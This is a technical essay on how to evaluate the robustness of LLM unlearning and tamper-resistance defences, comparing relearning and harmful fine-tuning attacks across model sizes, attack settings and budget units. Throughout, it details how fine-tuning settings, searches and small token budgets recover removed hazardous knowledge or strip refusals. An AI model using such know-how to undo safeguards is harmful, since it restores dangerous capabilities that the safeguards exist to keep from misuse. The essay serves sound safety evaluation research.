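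Training on unrelated questions can restore real knowledge, though. Yoon and colleagues cite work by Deeb and Roger in which training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions. Subtracting the effect of format training may therefore remove some real recovery. In Wang and Heckel's tests, accuracy on one mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset used for ordinary fine-tuning. And if it takes 100,000 questions to make models equally familiar with a test, that much training could undo the unlearning. Giving every model the practice questions before unlearning avoids this, but it doesn't help if unlearning then damages a model's ability to answer in the test's format.

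Researchers can avoid relying on the output format by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the text of each option. A refusal to choose a letter doesn't lower this score. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, this way, newer models had no apparent advantage, but one appeared when the same questions required a choice of letter. Researchers need to compare the correct text with the alternatives because, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out, wrong options can also become more probable during training. Some questions, such as those with "none of the above", make little sense unless the model is given all the options. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found consistent differences between the two formats for nearly every model it tested. If unlearning has suppressed the usual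 phrasing of an answer, the probability of the whole sentence may be low even though the model retains the name at the end, so researchers should supply the phrasing and score only the name.

Counting refusals and unreadable answers separately takes little work and shows how much of U is uncertain. In the RMU example, 16% of all answers were readable and correct, and 60% were unreadable. The model's true score could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if it knew none of the answers in the unreadable group, to 76%, if it knew all of them. Jang and colleagues put refusals, explanations and gibberish into one category, so readers can't tell which fault was most common. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* reports gibberish separately and takes the worst result across several forms of each question, so a failure caused by one awkward format is less likely to be mistaken for forgetting.

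## Was each model unlearned and attacked with equal care?

Gibberish output often means that unlearning went too far. The same unlearning settings can barely affect one model and ruin another, and in both cases the recovery score is poor evidence of how well unlearning worked. Badly chosen attack settings can also make a vulnerable model look resistant. A fair comparison needs models in a similar condition before the attack and an attack suited to each one.

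### The same settings on four models

Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-3B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. They list one group of settings for each method, with no separate settings for individual models. RMU, for example, ran for 500 batches of four texts at a learning rate of 0.00005, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They then used the same relearning attack on all four models.

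The table shows RMU results, averaged over the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. General accuracy is the MMLU score excluding the three subjects closest to WMDP.

| Model | Before unlearning (B) | After unlearning (U) | After the attack (R) | Absolute gain | General accuracy before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.9% | 32.6% | 50.7% | 18.1 | 54.5%, 54.6% |
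| Zephyr-7B | 54.6% | 26.4% | 54.2% | 27.8 | 60.4%, 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 29.4% | 56.8% | 27.4 | 65.7%, 64.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.8% | 71.9% | 72.0% | 0.1 | 80.7%, 81.9% |

The largest model gained almost nothing from the attack because RMU had never lowered its score on hazardous questions. Its small gain therefore doesn't show that it resisted the attack, and it finished with the highest score of the four models. The other three all returned to within half a point of their scores before RMU. Llama-3.2-3B gained less than the other two because RMU had lowered its score by less.

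Ten of the 12 methods, including RMU, left Qwen3-32B's biology accuracy slightly above its original 81.5%. Size may not be the reason, since Qwen3-32B also comes from a different family and was the only model whose weights Ataee and Triantafillou reduced to 4 bits to fit it into memory.

The choice of unlearning method can even change which of two models seems more fragile. With Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, the attack raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 30.2 points and Zephyr-7B's by only 1.2. With RSV, another method that alters activations, Zephyr-7B gained 26.9 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.2. In each case, unlearning had hardly changed the score of the model that seemed resistant.

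### Small changes, large changes and collapse

Ataee and Triantafillou built a framework called TRIAGE to describe what an unlearning method did inside a model. It measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight. Loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. For weight θᵢ, the sensitivity is

Fᵢ = average over texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²,

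where L is the loss on one text. The shift caused by unlearning is the size of the change in all these values, as a percentage of their original size:

shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖ × 100%.

TRIAGE computes this shift on three kinds of text: the forget set, adjacent material the model should keep (such as ordinary biology), and generic text from Wikipedia. It then sorts each unlearned model into one of four classes, applying the rules in the order shown. The examples come from Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP.

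| Class | Rule | Example | Shift on forget, adjacent and generic text | Absolute gain after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | All shifts are below 1.5% | ATU | 0.03%, 0.03%, 0.21% | 0.3 |
| Globally destructive | The generic shift exceeds 1% and is at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two | Gradient ascent | 4.17%, 6.86%, 15.26% | 0.0 |
| Partially localized | The forget shift exceeds the adjacent shift | RMU | 7.05%, 6.04%, 0.24% | 27.4 |
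| Collateral dominant | The adjacent shift is at least as large as the forget shift | NPO | 6.06%, 12.24%, 1.85% | 15.9 |

The 0.75 threshold comes from a gap in the data. Among 65 combinations of method and model with a measurable change on WMDP, none had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85, so any threshold in that range gives the same classes. The classes describe where a model changed, and Ataee and Triantafillou stress that a large shift doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Five of the 12 methods fell into the same class on all four models, but RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B, partially localized on both Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B.

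The size of the shift also helps to predict recovery. Ataee and Triantafillou attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and those with larger shifts on the forget set tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.65). All 11 began as the same model, so neither size nor generation can explain the pattern. If the same recipe shifts a large model more than a small one, the large model could recover more for that reason, and the difference would look like an effect of size.

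The relationship does not hold when a model collapses. The three destructive methods that Ataee and Triantafillou attacked on Llama-3.1-8B left its general accuracy between 24% and 27%, about chance level. These models gained at most 1.2 points from the attack, and the no-op models gained at most 0.6. A table of gains alone would make both groups look robust, even though the first had lost almost all its abilities and the second had lost none.

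Collapse can also produce the opposite error. Gradient ascent lowered Zephyr-7B's general accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%. The attack then raised its score on the forget set by 16.5 points, which looks like substantial recovery, but it also raised general accuracy to 54.5%. The attack restored about 83% of the general accuracy lost to gradient ascent and 55% of the lost accuracy on the forget set. It mostly repaired the model's general ability, and the hazardous knowledge returned as part of that repair.

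Gradient ascent used the same listed settings on Qwen3-32B, whose general accuracy rose from 80.7% to 81.8%. Comparing recovery between these two models would set a collapsed model against one that could still answer nearly everything. The results should therefore include general accuracy after the attack alongside R. If that accuracy rises steeply, at least part of the gain on the forget set probably comes from repairing the model's general ability.

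### Matching models at an operating point

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by choosing which unlearned models to attack based on how much each has forgotten and how much general ability it retains, rather than on its training settings. Together, these two measures make up the model's operating point. Two models at similar operating points may have needed quite different learning rates and numbers of steps to get there.

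Xiao and colleagues used this control to compare two unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline combined two existing techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of some of the model's layers away from their original values, and CIR removes the directions that many texts share from each update. The new method added Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which concentrates the changes in directions where the model's activations normally vary little. According to their analysis, fine-tuning reverses changes in those directions more slowly.

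In the main experiment on cybersecurity, the attack raised the baseline's score from 20.2% after unlearning to 37.2%, a gain of 17.0 points. With MCU, the score rose from 25.9% to 31.6%, a gain of 5.7 points. Measured by gain, MCU's advantage is 11.3 points, but the scores after the attack differ by only 5.6 points. The rest of the advantage comes from MCU's higher score before the attack.

To remove this ambiguity, Xiao and colleagues ran both methods up to the same limit on WikiText loss, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text. They saved the model after every pass through the forget set, attacked each version, and compared pairs of versions with nearly equal accuracy on the forget set. WikiText loss is given as a ratio to the original model's loss, so 1 means no change.

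| Test and method | Unlearning steps | WikiText loss | After unlearning (U) | After the attack (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, baseline | 96 | 1.0001 | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity, with MCU | 208 | 0.9991 | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology, baseline | 154 | 1.0007 | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology, with MCU | 231 | 1.0005 | 22.8% | 25.4% |

MCU kept an advantage of 6.3 points in cybersecurity and 4.2 in biology. It also needed more steps to reach the same point, so giving both methods equal numbers of steps would have compared them at different stages of forgetting. The evidence is still thin because the test sets were small. A fifth of the 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions in the forget sets were held out for testing, or about 41 and 29. The 4.2-point difference in biology is equivalent to little more than one question. The score averages the probability of the correct answer,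 so it should fluctuate less than a count of right answers, but a test this small can't show whether a difference of a few points is real.

Models matched on forget-set accuracy should also be compared on general ability. In the main cybersecurity results, RMU and RMU with CIR reached similar forget-set accuracy, at 28.7% and 28.0%. But plain RMU lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 52.8% and raised WikiText loss by about a fifth, while RMU with CIR still scored 64.1% on MMLU and had almost normal loss.

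Exam accuracy can also miss damage. On Qwen3-32B, gradient ascent slightly raised general accuracy but increased perplexity on Wikipedia text roughly tenfold. Perplexity is derived from loss and rises as the model gives the actual text lower probability. Matching models on both exam accuracy and text loss is therefore safer.

Xiao and colleagues matched two methods on one model. Matching two models is harder because they start with different abilities. In the invented example, unlearning brought both models down to 30%, but this removed 20 points from the smaller one and 40 from the larger. An experimenter could instead remove the same proportion of each model's score above guessing. Removing 80% of that margin would still bring the smaller model to 30%, but the larger one only to 34%.

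Remaining ability also needs a relative measure, such as the percentage rise in each model's own text loss. Even then, it may be impossible to match models exactly on both forgetting and remaining ability. In the Qwen2.5 experiments by Di Gennaro and colleagues, larger models kept more general utility for a similar amount of apparent forgetting. Damaging the larger model to equalize utility would create a model that no developer would release.

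A better approach is to attack several saved versions of each model, from lightly to heavily unlearned, and plot R against U for those whose text loss stays within an agreed limit. If the larger model has the higher R at every U, the ranking doesn't depend on where the experimenter stopped unlearning. If the curves cross, a single matched pair would have been misleading. For a decision about release, the most relevant point on each curve is where the developer would stop.

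### Why one attack setting can mislead

The learning rate is usually the most important fine-tuning setting. If it is too low, the attack may end before the model has changed much, and if it is too high, each step overshoots and the attack damages the model instead of restoring its knowledge. Llama 2's developers chose a lower rate for their larger models, which suggests that the best value varies between models.

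Suppose that an experimenter attacks the two models from the invented example at three learning rates. Both score 30% beforehand.

| Learning rate | Smaller model after the attack | Larger model after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 34% | 47% |
| 0.00003 | 41% | 55% |
| 0.0001 | 45% | 38% |

An experimenter who tuned the attack on the smaller model would choose a rate of 0.0001. Using that rate for both models would put the larger one seven points behind, as if its size had protected it. With the best rate for each model, the larger one is ten points ahead.

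Ataee and Triantafillou ran their attack at a single setting. They trained on 50 documents from the forget set, five times over, at a learning rate of 0.00001 and in batches of four, for about 65 steps. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights fixed. They explain that their learning rate is at the low end of the usual range, 0.00001 to 0.00005, and that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. They claim only that the attack ranks unlearned models fairly at a fixed budget.

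That is a reasonable basis for comparing methods on one model, but a weaker one for comparing models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For example, about 65 gentle steps repaired much of Zephyr-7B after gradient ascent but did almost nothing for the collapsed versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A longer attack or a higher learning rate might have repaired Llama as well, so its near-zero gains don't show that the knowledge couldn't be recovered.

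### Searching for the best attack on each model

The alternative is to search for a strong attack on each model separately. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *TAMPERBENCH* for 21 openly released models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They used Optuna, a program for automated searches, to try 40 settings of each of nine attacks on every model, or about 360 runs per model. They studied refusal of harmful requests rather than removed knowledge, so the scores are not evidence about unlearning, but the same search could be used for relearning attacks.

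They scored each attacked model with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. They kept the most harmful result among the settings that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10% of its original value. Without that limit, the search could favour attacks that severely damage the model's general abilities. Under full fine-tuning, the setting that made Qwen3-8B most harmful cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A relearning experiment needs a similar limit if it is meant to measure what an attacked model would know while remaining useful.

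For larger models, Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials per attack and tried only one or two of the nine attacks. With LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter counterpart 0.83, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81. The larger models scored higher despite shorter searches, so unequal effort is unlikely to explain their lead. But with an attack that trains the model to favor compliance over refusal, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B 0.89. So the apparent effect of size in the Qwen models depends on the attack, and a wider search on Qwen3-32B could still change the result.

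*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and *DETER*, whose findings on RMU conflict, also searched for attack settings separately for each model. Neither result can therefore be dismissed as the product of one fixed attack, though differences between the searches may still contribute to the disagreement.

Defences need tuning as well. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster, a method that prepares a model to resist harmful fine-tuning, against a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They then searched again for the best attacks, this time on the defended models. Tuned Booster lowered the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against a full-strength attack, every defended model still scored at least 0.82.

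The second search for attacks was essential, because a defence tuned to stop one attack may still fail against a slightly different one. Likewise, if researchers adjust the unlearning until a particular attack fails, they need to search for a new attack before claiming the model is robust. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers find that the best defences withstand only several hundred.

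### Equal numbers of trials

Giving every model 40 trials is fairer than giving one model 40 and another five, but it doesn't guarantee equally good attacks, because the range of settings searched may suit one model better than another. If the search covers learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001 and the best rate for one model is 0.0003, no number of trials will find it. If a model's best result comes from a setting at the edge of the range, the range is probably too narrow.

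Good settings may also be rarer for one model. Suppose that settings are drawn at random and a proportion p of them gives a near-best attack. The chance of finding at least one in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10% of settings work well on the smaller model, 40 random trials have a 98.5% chance of finding one. If only 2% work well on the larger model, the chance falls to 55%, which leaves a 45% chance that the larger model will look more resistant than it is. A 95% chance of finding a good setting requires about 149 trials on the larger model, compared with 29 on the smaller one. Searches that learn from earlier trials can do better than random ones, but they may settle too early on a mediocre setting.

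### The best of many noisy runs

A search also tends to overstate how well an attack works, because some runs score higher by chance on the particular questions in the test, and the search picks the highest of many scores. Suppose 40 attack settings are equally effective and their scores vary around the same true average only by chance. The best of the 40 will still be well above that average. The table gives the expected excess if the scores follow a normal distribution.

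| Number of runs | Excess if the standard deviation is 2 points | Excess if the standard deviation is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 4.3 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

Running the same number of attacks on each model doesn't remove the bias from taking the best score. If a larger model's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a smaller one's have a standard deviation of 2, taking the best of 40 runs on each would put the larger model about 6.5 points ahead even if the attacks were equally effective on both. The inflation is smaller when a few settings really are much better than the rest, because only those few are then likely to produce the top score.

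Reporting the best result within one run has a similar effect. Xiao and colleagues attacked their WMDP models for 100 passes through the training data and reported the highest accuracy reached. This avoids penalizing an attack that peaks early and then declines, but a model whose accuracy fluctuates more will tend to have a higher peak. To limit the problem, they averaged accuracy over windows of ten passes before taking the maximum.

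Selection can also favour the unlearning method. MCU excludes K dominant directions, and Xiao and colleagues chose K partly for low accuracy after the attack. They searched seven values from 1 to 64 and published biology results for five of them. Across those five, accuracy after the attack ranged from 24.2% to 36.7%, compared with 29.7% for the baseline without MCU. They used K = 8, which gave 26.4%, not the lowest accuracy. Still, a researcher who chose K after seeing the attack results could make MCU look better or worse than the baseline. If Xiao and colleagues used the same questions to choose K and to make the final comparison, some of MCU's advantage may come from that choice.

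Chance also affects whether an attack stays within the limit on damage to the model. Hossain and colleagues measured MMLU-Pro accuracy on 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, random error on that many questions is about two points, while the permitted drop of 10% is 4.5 points. Some attacks will therefore pass or fail by luck, and a search for the most harmful result will tend to keep those that passed by luck.

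### Controls for tuning

Researchers can remove much of this bias by using half of the test questions to choose the attack settings and the other half only for the final score. A setting that did well on the first half by luck should score lower on the second. This is practical with the full WMDP, which has 1,273 biology questions, since half of them still give a margin of random error of about two points. It is much harder with 29 held-out questions, which would leave about 15 in each half. The two halves also need to test different facts, or knowledge of the first half's answers could help on the second.

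After the search, the experimenter should repeat the chosen attack with several new random seeds and report the average and spread of these new runs. For a decision about release, the upper end of the spread also matters, because a real attacker can run the attack many times and keep the best model. But the attacker may find it difficult to tell which model is best without a list of correct answers.

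A plot of the best score so far against the number of trials shows whether the search was long enough. If the smaller model's curve has been flat since trial 15 and the larger model's is still rising at trial 40, the larger model needs more trials before the two can be compared. The plot should use scores on questions held out from selection, since the best score on the selection questions can keep rising by luck. A rising curve is good evidence that the attack isn't yet near its best, but a flat curve doesn't prove that it is, because every setting in the search range may be poor.

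Experimenters often can't afford equal searches, and the largest model usually gets the fewest trials. They can shorten the other searches to the same number of trials. If a 70-billion-parameter model had 30 trials and an 8-billion-parameter model had 40, the fairer comparison uses the smaller model's best result from its first 30. The remaining ten can still help estimate how much the larger model's score might have risen with a longer search.

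## In what unit should the attack budget be counted?

Two searches with the same number of trials can differ in how long each trial runs. Researchers measure that length in several units, and budgets equal in one unit can be very unequal in another. Depending on the unit, larger models can appear easier or harder to attack in the same results.

### Steps, examples, tokens and computation

A step is one update of the model's weights. Each step uses a batch of examples, and the batch size is the number of examples in it. Unique examples are the different texts or questions that the attacker has. A pass, often called an epoch, is one run through all of them. The number of passes follows from the other three quantities:

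passes = steps × batch size / unique examples.

Suppose an attacker has 1,350 examples and uses batches of 16. An attack of 16 steps trains the model on 256 examples, once each, which is less than a fifth of the data. A full pass takes about 85 steps, so an attack of 1,024 steps makes about 12 passes. The second attack is 64 times as long as the first but uses only about five times as many different examples, because every step after the 85th repeats earlier examples. If recovery levels off after the first pass, the model may be resistant to the attack, or the attacker may have run out of new text.

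Batch size also matters. A 16-step attack covers 256 examples with batches of 16 and 1,024 with batches of 64, but a paper could describe either attack as "16 steps".

Counting tokens accounts for differences in example length, since a multiple-choice question may have 100 tokens and a passage from a scientific article 2,000. But model families can split the same article into different numbers of tokens. Comparisons between such families should therefore use the same documents for every model and report the number of documents or characters as well as tokens.

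Computation is the number of arithmetic operations the attack requires. For fine-tuning that updates all the weights, it is approximately

computation = 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to change the weights takes about four more. LoRA avoids roughly two of those four because it leaves the original weights fixed. Training on the same number of tokens therefore takes ten times as much computation for a model with ten times as many parameters.

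Another possible unit is the share of pretraining, which is the number of attack tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. If the attack and pretraining both update all the weights, this equals the share of computation, because the factor of 6 × parameters cancels.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give enough detail to express one attack in all these units. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, in most cases after filtering out text related to biological threats. They then fine-tuned the models on that kind of text.

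| Unit | Size of the attack |
|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Unique examples | 80,000 |
| Passes | 2 |
| Tokens | 305 million |
| Computation | about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations |
| Share of pretraining | about 0.055% |

The attack used about 0.2% as many processor-hours as pretraining, four times the share calculated from tokens. It took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, compared with 15,632 for pretraining. The attack and pretraining ran on different processor models, and fine-tuning probably used its processors less efficiently, so estimates of an attacker's costs should use measured hours where possible.

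### How much earlier budgets vary

O'Brien and colleagues also listed the largest attack budgets in ten earlier papers that used fine-tuning to bring out hazardous biological knowledge. Steps ranged from 8 to 3,000, unique examples from 2 to 54,258 and batch size from 1 to 128. The table lists five of these budgets, from the teams led by Hu, Qian, Che, Łucki and Tamirisa, followed by the budget of O'Brien and colleagues' own attack. The last column is steps multiplied by batch size.

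| Source | Unique examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples including repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

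Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues, but Tamirisa and colleagues trained on about 21 times as many examples, so which attack was longer depends on the unit. The last column is only a rough guide, because O'Brien and colleagues recorded each paper's largest batch and longest run separately, and the two may come from different experiments. They also recorded the full length of each run, not the point at which the attack succeeded.

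This variation makes claims about resistance hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues cite a gap between the number of steps developers say their defences withstand and the number outside testers find, and the variation may distort that gap. If the testers used larger batches, the gap would be narrower when counted in examples than in steps.

Attacks that use the same number of examples can differ in strength. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues matched the number of relearning examples to the size of the forget set and compared three sources of data. The forget set itself restored the original performance with fewer samples than related material or unrelated text did. Matching the number of examples to the forget set also means that a larger forget set brings a larger attack. This is harmless when every model unlearns the same material, but it would favor the attack on any model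 that had more to forget.

### One set of results in four units

Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi provide the data for a fuller comparison in *DETER*. They pretrained models with 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their filtering baseline left out the 20% of the corpus that a classifier rated most medical. Their own method, also called DETER, adds active suppression to this filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents. They compared this with RMU, which they applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

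The attacker fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until its loss on unseen PubMed text fell to that of an unfiltered model of the same size. This measures tokens to threshold, the number of fine-tuning tokens a model needs to reach a stated level of performance. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models.

| Method | Tokens to threshold, 113M parameters | Tokens to threshold, 1,030M parameters | Ratio to filtering, 113M parameters | Ratio to filtering, 1,030M parameters |
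|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RMU after filtering | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | 1.34 | 1.47 |
| DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 3.05 | 20.36 |

Measured in tokens, RMU was slightly easier to undo in the larger model. Measured against filtering at the same size, it was slightly harder.

The other two units give much larger changes. At about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, the smallest model was trained on roughly 2.3 billion tokens and the largest on 20.6 billion. The tokens needed to undo RMU therefore fell about tenfold as a share of pretraining tokens, from 0.0075% for the smallest model to 0.00073% for the largest. The computation rose about eightfold, from 115 trillion operations to 927 trillion.

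The next table gives the value for the largest model divided by the value for the smallest. A ratio above 1 means the larger model took more to attack.

| Unit | Filtering | RMU after filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to threshold | 0.77 | 0.88 | 5.4 |
| Ratio to filtering | 1.00 | 1.10 | 6.7 |
| Share of pretraining | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Computation | 7.0 | 8.0 | 49 |

These conversions follow from the sizes of the models, the largest of which has 9.1 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the number of attack tokens changes by a factor d between them, computation changes by 9.1 × d and the share of pretraining by d / 9.1. The share therefore rises with size only if the number of tokens grows faster than the number of parameters. Even under DETER the share fell, from about 0.017% to 0.010%, although undoing DETER took more than five times as many tokens in the largest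 model. The method would therefore appear to weaken with size if the budget were counted as a share of pretraining, but to grow much stronger if it were counted in tokens.

The small changes for RMU may only reflect coarse measurement. Each attack step used 40,960 tokens, so the fall from 0.17 to 0.15 million is about half a step. RMU added 0.04 to 0.05 million tokens, or roughly one step, to the filtering figure at all four sizes. The safest reading is that RMU made the filtered models about one step harder to attack, with no clear trend. For DETER, the increase from about 10 steps to 51 is too large to come from coarse measurement. Stronger suppression can't explain it either, because the largest model had a weaker suppression setting than the others. But Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so the variation between pretraining runs is unknown.

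A large ratio can also describe an attack that needs little compute and text. Undoing DETER in the largest model took 20 times as many tokens as undoing filtering, but only about 13,000 trillion operations. One processor would finish in about 23 seconds at the speed O'Brien and colleagues recorded during pretraining. A real attack would run more slowly, but even at a tenth of that speed it would take only about four minutes. It would need about 1,000 passages of 2,048 tokens.

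### Why a similar experiment found a different trend

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford ran a similar experiment in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They also used medicine and PubMed, with models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They counted the tokens needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size and plotted the result as a share of pretraining computation. By that measure, both filtering and RMU weakened as models grew, and RMU weakened faster.

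At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing the stricter form of token filtering, which replaces individual medical tokens with a placeholder, took 13 times as many as undoing RMU.

The unit accounts for part of the downward trend. Rathi and Radford's largest model is 30 times the size of their smallest, and they increased the pretraining data roughly in proportion. If overcoming a defence took the same number of attack tokens at every size, the attack budget on their graph would therefore fall about thirtyfold. Only a steeper fall would show that larger models needed less text.

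The choice of unit can't explain why RMU fell faster than filtering, though. At any one model size, converting tokens to a share of pretraining divides both methods' figures by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. RMU took about 0.67 times as many tokens as document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest model and 1.47 times as many in Glarou and Jaggi's, a difference that must come from the experiments.

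The difference in starting models is a likely cause. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model pretrained with most medical text filtered out. An attacker had to overcome both the filtering and RMU, so it would be surprising if this took fewer tokens than overcoming filtering alone. Rathi and Radford appear to have applied RMU to the unfiltered model, since they treat RMU as an alternative to filtering. That model had learned medicine, so the attack only had to undo the unlearning. The finding that RMU stayed close to filtering in *DETER* is therefore weak evidence of how well RMU protects a model trained on unfiltered data.

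The two teams also tuned RMU differently. Rathi and Radford used the same settings for every model size, including a learning rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps. Glarou and Jaggi chose settings for each size, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00015 for the largest, and the weight on preserving harmless knowledge from 125 to 1. They also scaled RMU's random vector to each model's activations, because the same vector can have different effects in different models. Fixed settings may have suited Rathi and Radford's smaller models better than their larger ones, which would make RMU seem to weaken with size.

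The papers also differ in their main optimizer, the rule that turns the calculated error into changes in the weights. Rathi and Radford used AdamW. Glarou and Jaggi mainly used Muon, but also trained and attacked two smaller models with AdamW. For the 113-million-parameter model, undoing RMU took 0.32 million tokens with AdamW and 0.17 million with Muon, so raw token counts from the two papers aren't comparable. But the optimizer probably doesn't explain the opposite trends. With AdamW, the ratio of RMU to filtering rose from about 1.2 at 113 million parameters to 1.5 at 224 million, although with only two sizes and one fine-tuning seed.

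The texts used for unlearning also differed. Rathi and Radford took their forget set from PubMed, also the source of the attack data, and preserved the model's activations on Project Gutenberg books. Glarou and Jaggi used medical and non-medical web documents. Either choice could affect how quickly fine-tuning on PubMed reverses RMU.

### A threshold that gets harder with size

In both studies, the threshold is the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. Larger models trained on more text predict medical papers better, so the threshold becomes harder to reach as size increases. In *DETER*, undoing RMU took about the same number of tokens at every size, but the larger models had to reach a lower loss. Equal token counts therefore don't mean the models learned equally fast.

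An evaluator could instead use the same loss threshold for every model. This suits a safety decision if a certain level of knowledge is dangerous in any model. But a large model may pass the threshold before the attack begins. Rathi and Radford estimate that an unfiltered model could match the medical loss of their largest document-filtered model with about one-thirtieth of the pretraining computation. If data grows in proportion to parameters, computation grows with the square of model size, so the unfiltered model would be about 5.5 times smaller, with roughly 330 million parameters.

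The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model should therefore predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of that size. If the threshold were the loss of an unfiltered 113-million-parameter model, an attacker would need no tokens to reach it. That result could help a developer decide whether to release the model, but it does not measure how well filtering resists fine-tuning.

Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of more than 7,000 times for the stricter token filtering. This figure describes how much medical learning the filter prevented during pretraining, not how much training an attack requires. In *DETER*, the largest model trained with similar token filtering reached its threshold after 0.23 million tokens, about 0.001% of pretraining. An attacker can therefore bring PubMed loss back to the unfiltered level with far less training than the figure of 7,000 might suggest.

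### Matching the unit to the question

If suitable text is scarce, the budget should count unique material. An attacker who wants a private person's records may have only a few documents but can easily repeat them. With 100 medical passages of 2,048 tokens each, or about 0.2 million tokens, the *DETER* figures imply that one pass would be enough to undo filtering or RMU, but not DETER, in either the smallest or the largest model. Several passes might recover more. Glarou and Jaggi used each passage only once, so their results can't show how far repetition can replace new text.

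If computing power is scarce, the budget should count operations, processor-hours or money, including what is used to search for good attack settings. Running 40 trials of equal length takes 40 times as much computation as running one, but no new text. An equal computation budget also allows more training on a smaller model. With 1,000 trillion operations, an attacker could fine-tune the smallest model in *DETER* on about 1.5 million tokens but the largest on 0.16 million. Both amounts are enough to undo RMU, but the surplus is much larger for the smallest model.

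To compare how efficiently models relearn, a researcher should hold the attack text fixed and count tokens, or documents if the models tokenize text differently. Dividing each model's count by the count for a filtered model of the same size helps account for differences in how fast models learn the subject. But the ratio depends on the quality of the filter and becomes unstable when the filtered model needs only two or three steps.

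Expressing the attack budget as a share of pretraining can help a developer compare the cost of undoing a safeguard with the cost of building the model. It might also be reasonable if attackers' resources grew in line with developers' spending. But an attacker who downloads a model didn't pay for that training, and the amount the developer spent on pretraining doesn't change how much work fine-tuning takes.

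Measuring an attack as a share of pretraining is especially misleading across generations. Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B on at least 7.5 times as much text as Llama 2 7B, so if an attack took a million tokens on each, its share would be at least 7.5 times smaller for Llama 3. Llama 3 would seem much more fragile, even though the attack used the same amount of text on two models of similar size.

The number of steps rarely measures a resource that limits an attacker, but it is worth reporting with the batch size because other researchers need both to repeat the attack.

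### Fixed budgets, thresholds and recovery curves

After choosing a unit, researchers can compare either the models' scores after a fixed budget or the budgets the models need to reach a threshold. These two methods can rank models differently. The invented example below again uses the smaller model that scored 50% before unlearning and the larger one that scored 70%.

| Attack tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
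|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 million | 40% | 43% |
| 0.3 million | 45% | 55% |
| 1 million | 49% | 63% |
| 3 million | 50% | 69% |

After 0.3 million tokens, the larger model is ten points ahead and looks more vulnerable. If the threshold is one point below each model's original score, the smaller model reaches it after 1 million tokens and the larger after 3 million, so the larger looks more resistant. If the threshold is 45% for both, the larger model reaches it first. All three comparisons are correct, and the whole table shows why they differ.

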